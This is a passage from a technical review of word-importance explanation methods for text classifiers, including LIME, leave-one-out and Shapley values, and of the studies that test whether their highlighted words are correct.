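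The fixed scores are linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, each word's LIME score is the sum of its scores for those functions. The OR score above follows from this, since OR equals "broken is present" plus "refund is present" minus AND. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its LIME explanation is the average of theirs, apart from sampling noise. Leave-one-out is also linear. For both methods, the functions must add on the scale used to compute the scores. If their probabilities add, their log-odds scores may not.

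For a wide kernel and a long text, Mardaoui and Garreau found a simpler way to read a score. It is approximately

3 × (average output when word j is present − the same average taken over all words)

Under the AND rule, for example, copies that keep "broken" tend to keep more words in general, so two-thirds of them also contain "refund", and their average output is 2/3. Among copies that keep a given irrelevant word, the average is 1/2. The difference is 1/6, and three times that is 1/2, as before. On this reading, LIME's score compares a word with the other words in the text, averaged over copies of all lengths.

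### Small decision trees

If a classifier's output depends only on whether one particular word is present, LIME's score for that word approaches 1 and its scores for all other words approach 0 as the number of copies grows. By linearity, LIME also recovers the coefficients of any classifier that adds up a fixed amount for each word present.

For small decision trees, the scores are reasonable but harder to interpret. Mardaoui and Garreau's example tree outputs 1 if the text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a text of 30 distinct words that include all three, their formulas give LIME scores of 0.56 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the other two at the default width. Leave-one-out gives all three words 0, because no single deletion changes the output. LIME is more useful here because its scores identify all the words in the rule and rank "food", which is sufficient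 on its own, highest.

LIME can give a nonzero score to a word the classifier's rule doesn't use, whereas leave-one-out always gives such a word zero. For the AND rule on a five-word text, LIME with a wide kernel gives each of the three irrelevant words −0.05. The error is negligible in longer texts, about −0.0004 at 30 words and the default kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau note that LIME for tables of numbers provably ignores unused features, but that they could not prove the same for text. The five-word example shows that LIME for text doesn't ignore unused words in general.

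Neither method can give a score to a word that isn't in the text. If a classifier labels a complaint "urgent" because the word "thanks" is missing, the explanation never shows this, because every altered copy lacks "thanks" too.

### Linear classifiers on TF-IDF values

Many older text classifiers describe a text by its TF-IDF values, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. These are high for words that occur often in the text but rarely in other documents. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau study, a word that occurs m times in the text and appears in Nⱼ of N documents starts with the value

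m × (log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1)

In a collection of 9,999 documents, a word found in 99 of them gets a value of 5.6 per occurrence, while a word found in all of them gets 1. The values for a text are then rescaled so that their squares add up to 1.

A linear classifier multiplies each TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds the results. If no single word dominates the text, LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 × its coefficient × its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because, when words are removed from a copy of the text, rescaling raises the TF-IDF values of the words that remain. The formula's derivation assumes a wide kernel and a long text, but the formula matched LIME's output well at the default kernel width on a review with 29 distinct words. At a width of 0.05 it overestimated the scores, which the authors attribute to the wide-kernel assumption and possibly the ridge penalty.

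Leave-one-out ranks the words almost the same way as LIME, but its scores don't include the factor of 1.36. Removing a word subtracts its coefficient times its TF-IDF value from the classifier's score. It also raises the other words' TF-IDF values slightly, by about 2% if the removed word's value was 0.2. For this kind of classifier, there is little reason to prefer LIME, which needs thousands of queries.

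### A classifier with attention

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extended the analysis to a classifier closer to BERT. BERT and most later language models use attention, which gives each token a positive weight and uses those weights to average the vectors that represent the tokens. Researchers have often treated these weights as explanations in themselves. The paper's classifier has a single layer with several sets of attention weights, called heads, followed by a linear step that turns the averaged vectors into a score.

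When LIME replaces each removed word with an "unknown" token, a word's score is approximately proportional to its own contribution minus the contribution the unknown token would make in the same position. Each contribution is the token's attention weight multiplied by its vector, then passed through the final linear step.

A word can therefore receive a lot of attention and still score zero if the final step cancels its effect. Scores can also be negative, unlike attention weights. In one review, "popular" had the highest attention weight, while LIME highlighted "questionable" as counting against the positive label. The paper concludes that LIME and gradient-based methods reveal more about this classifier than the attention weights do.

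The formula also shows that a word's score depends on its replacement. If the unknown token contributes as much as the word it replaces, LIME gives the word a score near zero even if it mattered to the prediction. The authors therefore call for a careful choice of replacement.

The approximation closely matched LIME's output on a 99-token review. It relies on a wide kernel and a long text, and the proof assumes that no word is repeated. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up in a network with several layers. The smallest standard BERT model for English has 12 layers, so the formula only suggests what can happen in such networks.

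### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the people who produced it. To apply it to a text, we start with no words and add them back one at a time. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when we add that word, over all possible orders.

Under AND, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the second of the two words is added. Each word is added second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Under OR, the output rises when the first word is added, which again gives 1/2 each.

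As a formula, with d words and f(S) for the output when only the words in S are present:

φᵢ = (1/d) × the sum, over all sets S without word i, of (f(S with i) − f(S)) / C(d − 1, |S|)

C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size, so each size counts equally. Shapley values have several properties that suit an explanation:

- They add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for an empty one.
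- Two words with identical effects get equal values.
- A word that never changes the output gets zero.
- If a classifier is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

Leave-one-out has all of these properties except the first. Its scores add up to 2 under AND and 0 under OR, although the output changes by 1 in both cases. At the default width, LIME's scores add up to about 1.3 under AND and about 0.7 under OR.

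Exact Shapley values require an output for every subset of the words. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates them with the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME. Its weight for a copy that keeps k of d words is

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, so the surrogate has to match the classifier's scores for both exactly. For a 30-word text, the copies that keep 29 words have a total weight of 1, as do those that keep only one, while those that keep 15 total 0.13. KernelSHAP therefore relies most on nearly complete and nearly empty texts, whereas LIME's kernel gives almost no weight to the nearly empty ones.

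LIME's surrogate doesn't have to match the prediction it explains. In the 30-word example at the default width, it predicts about 0.9 for the full text under AND and 1.1 under OR, although both classifiers output 1. Koriche and colleagues found the same mismatch systematically in experiments on classification and regression tasks. Their method forces the surrogate to match. LIME sometimes had a lower average error than their method over the sampled inputs, which they attribute to LIME not having this constraint.

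### Explanation by removal

*Explaining by Removing* describes 26 explanation methods by the same three choices: how to remove features, which output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into scores. The choices are independent, so leave-one-out and LIME can use the same placeholder and measure the same probability, and differ only in how they turn the measurements into scores.

The paper also proves that the linear fit can reproduce other methods if there is no penalty on the coefficients. If only the full text and the single deletions have weight, the fit gives leave-one-out scores. If only the empty text and one-word texts have weight, it gives the change from adding each word to an empty text. The KernelSHAP weights give Shapley values. Equal weights on all possible masks give Banzhaf values, also from game theory, which average a word's effect over all subsets of the other words.

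A very wide kernel in LIME does not give Banzhaf values, because LIME draws the number of removed words first and so samples very short and very long copies more often than a uniform choice of masks would. With two words the difference doesn't show, but it does when a rule requires three:

| Method (30 distinct words) | AND, two words | OR, two words | AND, three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
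| LIME, default width | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Adding the word to an empty text | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the classifier's output changes when one word is removed from the complete text. Under OR, "broken" scores 0 because deleting it alone would not change the decision. That score is misleading for someone who wants to know which words the decision is based on.

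*Explaining by Removing* favours Shapley values as the most complete summary because they account for combinations of words and add up to the total change, but it accepts that the best choice can depend on the use. In their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a question of which properties one prefers. They want researchers to report the assumptions behind their scores, including how they chose the altered inputs. For LIME, that would mean reporting at least the sampling scheme, the removal method and the kernel width, since changing the width alone can reverse the sign of a score.

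Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar conclusion by treating LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion as linear approximations of the same classifier over different sets of altered inputs. They prove that if no linear model can match the classifier everywhere, any linear explanation that works well on one set of inputs must fail on another. Under the AND rule, the surrogate for leave-one-out is "broken" + "refund" − 1, where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It is exact for the full text and for every copy with one word removed, but it predicts −1 instead of 0 when both words are missing. Every linear surrogate differs from the AND rule by at least 0.25 on at least one copy.

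Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the classifier exactly whenever the classifier is linear. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't help choose between methods that meet it.

### From simple rules to trained networks

Some of these results apply to any classifier. LIME's scores converge as long as the classifier's output stays within fixed limits, which a probability always does. Linearity and the narrow-kernel limit also hold for a trained network. These results show what LIME computes, but the evidence that its scores are sensible comes from classifiers with rules so simple that we know in advance what the scores should be.

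*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gap can't be closed in general. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows the possible classifiers to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. Shapley-based explanations are informative in this sense if we know that the classifier is a shallow decision tree, but not if we know only that it is a decision tree. Similarly, gradients are informative for functions that change slowly, but not for arbitrary smooth functions.

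The work concerns tables of numbers and treats LIME only as an approximate gradient, so the theorems don't directly cover the removal of words. The toy rules show a related problem, though, because a reader who sees two scores of 0.50 from a very wide kernel can't tell AND from OR. Leave-one-out separates those two rules, but it gives OR the same zeros as a classifier that always outputs 1. Separating all three requires measuring what happens when both words are removed together, which is the purpose of interaction scores. Günther and colleagues also propose supplying more information, such as a guarantee that the classifier is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

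The toy rules AND and OR also treat a fragment exactly as they treat a complete complaint, but a trained network may not. Suppose a classifier follows the AND rule when at least half of the 30 words are present and outputs 1 for anything shorter. Its leave-one-out scores are the same as the AND rule's, but LIME's scores at the default width fall from 0.64 to about 0.53 for "broken" and "refund", and each of the 28 irrelevant words gets about −0.04. The classifier and the AND rule agree on every text that still has at least half its words, so the whole difference comes from shorter fragments that no customer would send.

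## Tests of whether the highlighted words are the right ones

A trained network rarely comes with a written rule to check the scores against, and explanation methods can contradict each other on the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which two methods explained the same BERT model. One gradient method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while LIME gave it the lowest. A developer can't tell from these two explanations whether the model relies on famous names.

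Researchers have tried several ways to decide which explanation is right. They build classifiers for which they already know the right explanation, delete the highlighted words and see how the output changes, retrain the classifier without those words, or ask people. Leave-one-out and LIME do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

### Recovering the words of simple classifiers

To know which words an explanation should highlight, Ribeiro and colleagues limited each classifier to at most ten words of any one review, so that anyone could read off which words it used. The classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. The book and DVD sets each had 2,000 reviews, 400 of them for testing. Each explanation method returned up to ten words per review, and its recall was the share of the words used by the classifier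 that appeared in that list.

LIME's recall was above 90% for both types of classifier on both sets of reviews. One of the methods it was compared with picked ten words at random. Another, based on Parzen windows, fitted a smooth approximation of the classifier to the whole dataset and used the gradient of that approximation. A third, the greedy procedure, is similar to leave-one-out. It removes the word that contributes most to the predicted label, then the next, until the label changes or ten words are gone. It matched the Parzen method on logistic regression but did substantially worse on decision trees, because removing one word from a tree's input often changes nothing, as with the OR rule.

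The conditions suited LIME. These classifiers use only the presence or absence of words, the same information LIME's masks record. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 copies per review, three times the package's default, and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation. Recall also doesn't penalise irrelevant words. If the classifier used three words of a review, a list of ten words that includes those three scores 100% even though the other seven are wrong.

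Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users deciding whether to trust a prediction. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated users had to make the same judgment from the explanation alone. Across four types of classifier, LIME's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100, compared with 81.7 to 94.3 for the Parzen method and 45.0 to 58.1 for the greedy procedure.

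The greedy result is weak evidence against leave-one-out. Simulated users of LIME could subtract the weights of the untrustworthy words and see whether the label still held. The greedy procedure gives words no weights, so its users rejected every prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. Ten random words include an untrustworthy one about 94% of the time, so a rule like this rejects almost everything. Leave-one-out gives each word a numerical score, which a user could have subtracted as with LIME.

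### Planted cue words

Bastings and colleagues took the idea of a known answer to neural networks by planting the answer in the training data. They copied texts from an existing dataset, inserted artificial tokens that occur nowhere else, and set the label according to those tokens. The additions made each dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** the presence of #0 or #1 fixes the label.
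- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 fixes the label, but only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first fixes the label.

They then checked that the networks had learned the cues. On test texts that all contained a cue, the BERT classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. The cue alone must therefore account for the difference.

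A method's precision is the share of its top-scored tokens that are cue tokens. Only the top token is counted if the cue is a single token, and the top two are counted otherwise. The table shows the precision of LIME with 3,000 copies and of the plain gradient, which scores each token by the length (L2 norm) of its gradient vector. Each cell lists results for SST-2, IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, in that order.

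| Cue | BERT, LIME | BERT, gradient | LSTM, LIME | LSTM, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 |
| Token in context | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 |
| Ordered pair | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |

LIME finds single cue words almost perfectly and is less reliable with pairs, but it never does very badly. The gradient is much better on BERT and much worse on the LSTM, so a developer who has tested a method on one architecture can't assume that it works on another.

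For single tokens in toxic comments, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Interpreto's default of 100 copies looks too low for texts of this length. Replacing a word with the "unknown" token gave better precision on average than deleting it.

Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every cue token. For the token-in-context cue on SST-2, with BERT, LIME's average depth was 7. Its precision of 0.88 means that it left one of the two cue tokens out of its top two in about 24% of the texts. For the average to reach 7, the missing token must have been at about position 23, in sentences that average 22 tokens including the cue. LIME was therefore ranking the missing token at the very bottom, among the words that count against the prediction.

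That could be LIME's mistake, or it could correctly describe how the network treats a text with half of the cue missing, since accuracy on complete texts doesn't show what the network does with fragments. The result isn't explained by the rest of the review supporting the same label and making the cue partly redundant. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with cues that contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

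These tests didn't include leave-one-out. It should work on the paired cues, because removing either token breaks the rule. But none of the three cues gives the network two signals that are each sufficient alone, which is the case where leave-one-out is known to fail. The results also come from a single training run per classifier, on models from 2018 or earlier. Delaunay has since used the same idea, planting rules in the instructions of models from autumn 2026.

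### Deletion tests

Planting a cue requires training a new classifier, so it can't show whether an explanation of an existing one is correct. Deletion tests can be run on any classifier. If the top-scored words matter, removing them should lower the probability of the predicted label, and keeping only them should preserve it.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scored words, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word review a probability of 0.95 for "positive". Without its two top-scored words, the review gets 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. The two words alone get 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Both measures are part of ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 as a benchmark for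 explanations of text classifiers.

The number of words to remove is arbitrary, so the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the fall in probability over several numbers of removed words. If the probability starts at 0.95 and drops to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.35 after removing one, two and three words, the falls are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.60, and the AOPC is 0.38. Some papers also include the fall of zero before any removal, which lowers the AOPC in this example to 0.29. Others fix the share of words to remove and average only over texts. AOPC figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even for the same classifier.

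An explanation can get the best possible score on one of these measures and the worst on the other. In the complaint where either "broken" or "refund" is enough for an output of 1, an explanation that names only "broken" has a sufficiency of 0, the best value, and a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst. If the classifier instead needs both words, the same explanation has a sufficiency of 1, the worst value, and a comprehensiveness of 1, the best.

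Deletion tests have the same weakness as the methods they assess, because both run the classifier on text damaged by removing words. Comparing the results with random deletions only partly helps, since methods that remove words the same way as the test still have an advantage.

### A comparison across three architectures

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ran a deletion test on three tasks: e-SNLI, the sentiment of tweets, and the sentiment of film reviews averaging 835 tokens. They used BERT, an LSTM, and a convolutional network (which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words), and trained each classifier five times. Their "occlusion" method is leave-one-out with a zero in place of the removed token.

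They masked the top-scored 10% of each text, then 20%, and so on to 100%, and summarised the classifier's performance over the whole range as an area. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes performance collapse early. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
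| Gradient × input (L2 norm) | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |

LIME beat leave-one-out on all three tasks, and the gradient method beat both. Leave-one-out's margins over random scores are small, even on short texts. For e-SNLI, the paper prints the same mean and spread for random scores as for another method, Shapley value sampling. This looks like a copying error, and it isn't clear which of the two entries is wrong.

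On the film reviews, leave-one-out and LIME did worse than random scores, and no method did clearly better than random. Masking the words that leave-one-out ranked highest hurt BERT less than masking words at random. Uninformative scores would have given a result near 49, so they don't explain the 69. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the length of the reviews is the cause. LIME's results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13.7 on this task.

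Which of the two methods does better depends on the architecture. On tweets, where lower scores are better, leave-one-out beat LIME for both the LSTM (48.7 against 55.0) and the convolutional network (61.2 against 65.8). The best gradient method scored about 36 for both networks.

Atanasova and colleagues measured four other properties, including how well the scores indicate the classifier's confidence. LIME, leave-one-out and Shapley sampling did best on this property, as expected, since they work by measuring changes in confidence. When all five properties were averaged, LIME came first in two of the nine combinations of task and architecture, including BERT on e-SNLI. Gradient methods came first in most of the others.

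### Retraining without the highlighted words

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of damaging the text. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced it for images in 2019. For text, the researcher scores the words of every training and test example, deletes, say, the top-scoring 10%, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new classifier has learned from texts with gaps, so the gaps no longer disrupt its predictions. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletions, the scores picked out informative words.

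Informative words often have substitutes. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "superb", and the test deletes "brilliant", the retrained classifier can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate. The score for "brilliant" then looks wrong even if the original classifier relied on it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* with a recursive version of the test, which masks some words, retrains the classifier, recomputes the scores and repeats. They tested four gradient and attention measures, but not leave-one-out or LIME, on eight datasets, and found that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

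Retraining has other problems that recursion doesn't fix. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that it takes a lot of computation, tests a different classifier from the one in use, and leaks the correct label. For example, a method that deletes the evidence for the correct label removes praise from positive reviews and complaints from negative ones. The new classifier can then learn that a review containing complaints but no praise was originally positive. Its accuracy stays high because the explanations were good, but high accuracy counts against them in this test.

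### Classifiers trained to read masked text

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by masking tokens when they first train the classifier. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, from none to all. This training covers every degree of masking, so the inputs in a deletion test are no longer unlike those the classifier was trained on. They did this with RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on 16 datasets.

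The extra training didn't reduce accuracy on complete texts. On fully masked texts, the specially trained classifiers did at least as well as always guessing the most common label, while ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse. A statistical test also showed that partly masked texts generally produced normal internal activations in the specially trained classifiers.

The deletion test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, rescores the rest, masks another 10%, and so on. The result is the average gap between the accuracy curve under this masking and the curve under random masking, so higher is better.

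| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 12.2 | 28.5 |

bAbI-2 is a set of artificial stories with questions. Beam search looks directly for the order of masking that does best on this very test, so its first place is no surprise. Leave-one-out came close behind on SST-2 in about half the time, and on bAbI-2 in about a thirtieth of it. Madsen and colleagues did not test LIME.

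Much of leave-one-out's lead over the gradient on SST-2 comes from the sign of its scores. Signed leave-one-out first masks only the words that support the label, which leaves the contrary evidence in place and pushes the classifier to the opposite answer. An ideal method that ignored sign would score about 30 on SST-2, because it could at most reduce the classifier to guessing. When leave-one-out also ignores sign, it leads the gradient by only four points.

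Leave-one-out was barely better than random in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, but near the top in the one by Madsen and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments could each have contributed. Madsen and colleagues trained their RoBERTa classifiers on masked text, so masking a single word gave a cleaner signal. They used the mask token in both the test and the method, whereas Atanasova and colleagues used a zero in one and a mask in the other. Madsen and colleagues also recomputed the scores after every step. This helps leave-one-out with redundant words because, when either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing one lets the other get its full score.

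No experiment separates these causes. Madsen and colleagues didn't run their test on ordinary RoBERTa classifiers because they thought the result would be invalid. Leave-one-out may therefore work well only on classifiers trained for it, which would make it of little use to someone with an existing model.

The gradient was the best method for finding planted cues in BERT, but signed leave-one-out easily beats it on SST-2. A planted cue overrides everything else in the text, so a method only needs to find the word with the largest effect. In an ordinary review, some words support the label and others oppose it, and a method that can't tell them apart masks both.

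### Agreement with human highlights

The usual measure of agreement with human highlights is mean average precision. For each word that people highlighted, it takes that word and all the words the method ranked above it, and computes the share of them that people highlighted. The average of these shares is the text's average precision. If people highlighted two words and the method ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The method's score is the mean over all texts.

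Atanasova and colleagues report these figures for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient × input (L2 norm) | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |

Random word scores do well on tweets because people highlighted about half of the words, and badly on film reviews because they highlighted only about 7%. A score of 0.7 can therefore be modest for tweets but would be extraordinary for film reviews. On the film reviews, leave-one-out scored 0.091 on a trained BERT, only slightly above its 0.084 on a BERT with random weights. Either its highlights there barely reflect what the classifier learned about films, or what the classifier learned is very different from what people marked.

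These results measure plausibility, and some of them conflict with the deletion test. On e-SNLI, leave-one-out is closer to human opinion than LIME but worse at finding words whose removal hurts the classifier. On film reviews, LIME agrees with people more than random scores do, but it does worse than random in the deletion test. People mark the words that justify the right answer, while a classifier may rely on other words to reach it.

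Researchers still use human highlights as the standard of correctness. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of LIME in which a language model fills the gaps left by removed words, and compares it with ordinary LIME on 150 texts. The classifiers are still BERT models. The paper reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a word people highlighted gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The new method scored 0.681 on SST-2 and 0.598 on CoLA, a set of sentences that people judged grammatical or not. These scores are 34% and 135% above ordinary LIME's, which puts LIME at about 0.51 and 0.25.

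A result of 0.25 means that LIME systematically scored the highlighted words below the rest. This is more likely to come from the set-up than from LIME, so the comparison is poor evidence about the method. All the CoLA sentences in the test were ungrammatical, but LIME by default explains the label with index 1, which is "grammatical" in CoLA. If Mihaila and colleagues kept the default, every sign would be reversed. The same mistake would reverse the signs for half of a balanced set of film reviews and bring the result close to 0.5, as happened on SST-2. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, although the default for text is 25.

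The annotators didn't always agree with each other either. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.84 across the three datasets, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

### Choosing between classifiers with LIME's help

Some experiments test whether explanations help people perform a task. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them explanations of predictions by the two classifiers of "Christianity" and "Atheism" posts. One classifier had learned from the original newsgroup posts, and the other from a version with many of the misleading words removed. One misleading word is "Posting", which appears in 22% of the original training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group.

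To find out which classifier was really better, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The first classifier was right on 57.3% of them and the second on 69.0%, although the first had been more accurate on newsgroup posts, with 94.0% against 88.6%. Each worker saw six posts, with six highlighted words per classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and way of choosing the posts.

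Most workers chose correctly with every method, and LIME did better than the greedy procedure. Showing workers varied posts that cover many important words also helped a lot compared with showing them random posts. In a related experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by crossing out words that seemed irrelevant, over three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each. Neither task needs precise scores, because a worker only has to notice that words like "Posting" have nothing to do with religion. A worker could still notice this from an explanation that gets half of its words wrong.

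### Predicting what the classifier will do

A harder test is whether people who have seen explanations can predict the classifier's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticise three earlier studies for asking people to predict the output for the same text they had just seen explained. The explanation can then give the answer away, and LIME's usually does, because the weights add up to a predicted probability. One of the three studies is Dong Nguyen's 2018 comparison of automatic and human evaluation of explanations for text classifiers.

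Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Their text classifier was an LSTM that labelled excerpts from film reviews with 81% accuracy. A second classifier used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. There were two tasks:

- **New texts:** students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new texts. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
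- **Edited texts:** students saw a text, the classifier's prediction and an edited version of the text, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this without explanations and then with them.

Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true label.

Without explanations, students predicted the text classifier's output correctly 62.7% of the time. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.6 to +10.6. For the income classifier, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points from 70.7%, with an interval from about 2 to 20 points. The text result comes from only 190 responses and is compatible with either a useful benefit or harm, so it doesn't show that LIME fails on text. Any benefit is probably smaller than about ten points, though.

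The reason for the difference may be that every person in the income data has the same variables, such as age and education, so what someone learns from one example applies to the next. But the five words that LIME highlights in one film review may never appear in another.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the prediction. LIME had the highest average of the five methods for text, 4.78. But the ratings didn't predict whether a student would get the edited version right. A rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what users can do with an explanation.

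One of the edited texts shows how a LIME explanation can fail. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. LIME had given its five words weights below 0.04 and its constant term 0.91, which suggested that changing those words would matter little. But the weights couldn't reflect the effect of adding "devoid", which wasn't in the original text. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

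## Experiments on how a word is removed

When removing a word changes the classifier's output, part of the change may come from the damage to the text. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* gives an example in which this damage inflates a token's importance score. Its classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, although the comma carries no information about the film.

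Conversely, the classifier's output can stay high after a word is removed, even though the remaining text no longer supports the prediction. The word then gets a score near zero, although any human reader would consider it important.

### Nonsense that keeps its label

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found many such cases with a procedure they call input reduction. It repeatedly removes the word with the lowest leave-one-out score and recomputes the scores for the remaining words, for as long as the model gives the same answer. To save time, they estimated the scores from gradients, which they say selects the same words.

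They tested three models, one each for SNLI (the inference dataset that e-SNLI extends), SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and VQA (questions about an image). They shortened only the second sentence in SNLI and only the question in SQuAD and VQA, so the model still had the complete first sentence, paragraph or image.

The shortest versions that kept the model's answer averaged 1.5 words for SNLI and 2.3 for the other two tasks. For example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

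People could not do the same. On SQuAD, crowd workers' F1 score fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones. On SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. It fell less for contradictions (76.2% to 60.6%) and hardly at all for neutral pairs, which people found hard even in full.

One SQuAD question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph names practice sites for two teams. If "Broncos" is removed, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still answers "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. Leave-one-out would therefore give "Broncos" a low score and not highlight it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the explanation. The score is faithful because the model ignores the word, even though the result looks implausible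 to a reader.

Other cases are harder to interpret because the scores can change abruptly after a deletion that barely affects the output. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score after one deletion and the lowest after two. A reader can't detect such changes from a single set of leave-one-out scores.

Because input reduction searches for fragments that keep the model's answer, it shows that such fragments exist for most inputs, but not how common they are among LIME's random copies. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it gave the same answer 81.3% of the time, so the fragments are not just quirks of one network.

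Feng and colleagues lessened the problem by further training the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words with no loss of accuracy on full questions, and crowd workers' F1 score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

### What takes the word's place

Researchers have tried several removal methods in the hope of separating a word's influence from the damage:

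- **Deletion** closes the gap, so every later word moves forward one position.
- **A zero vector** replaces the list of numbers that represents the word and leaves the other words where they were.
- **A padding token** is the symbol that normally fills the unused space after a short text. Some papers call this "zero" because the token is number 0 in BERT's vocabulary, so "zero" can refer to two different removal methods.
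- **An unknown token** normally stands for anything outside the vocabulary.
- **A mask token** marks the hidden words that BERT learned to predict. BERT saw it constantly in its first round of training, but usually not while learning to classify.
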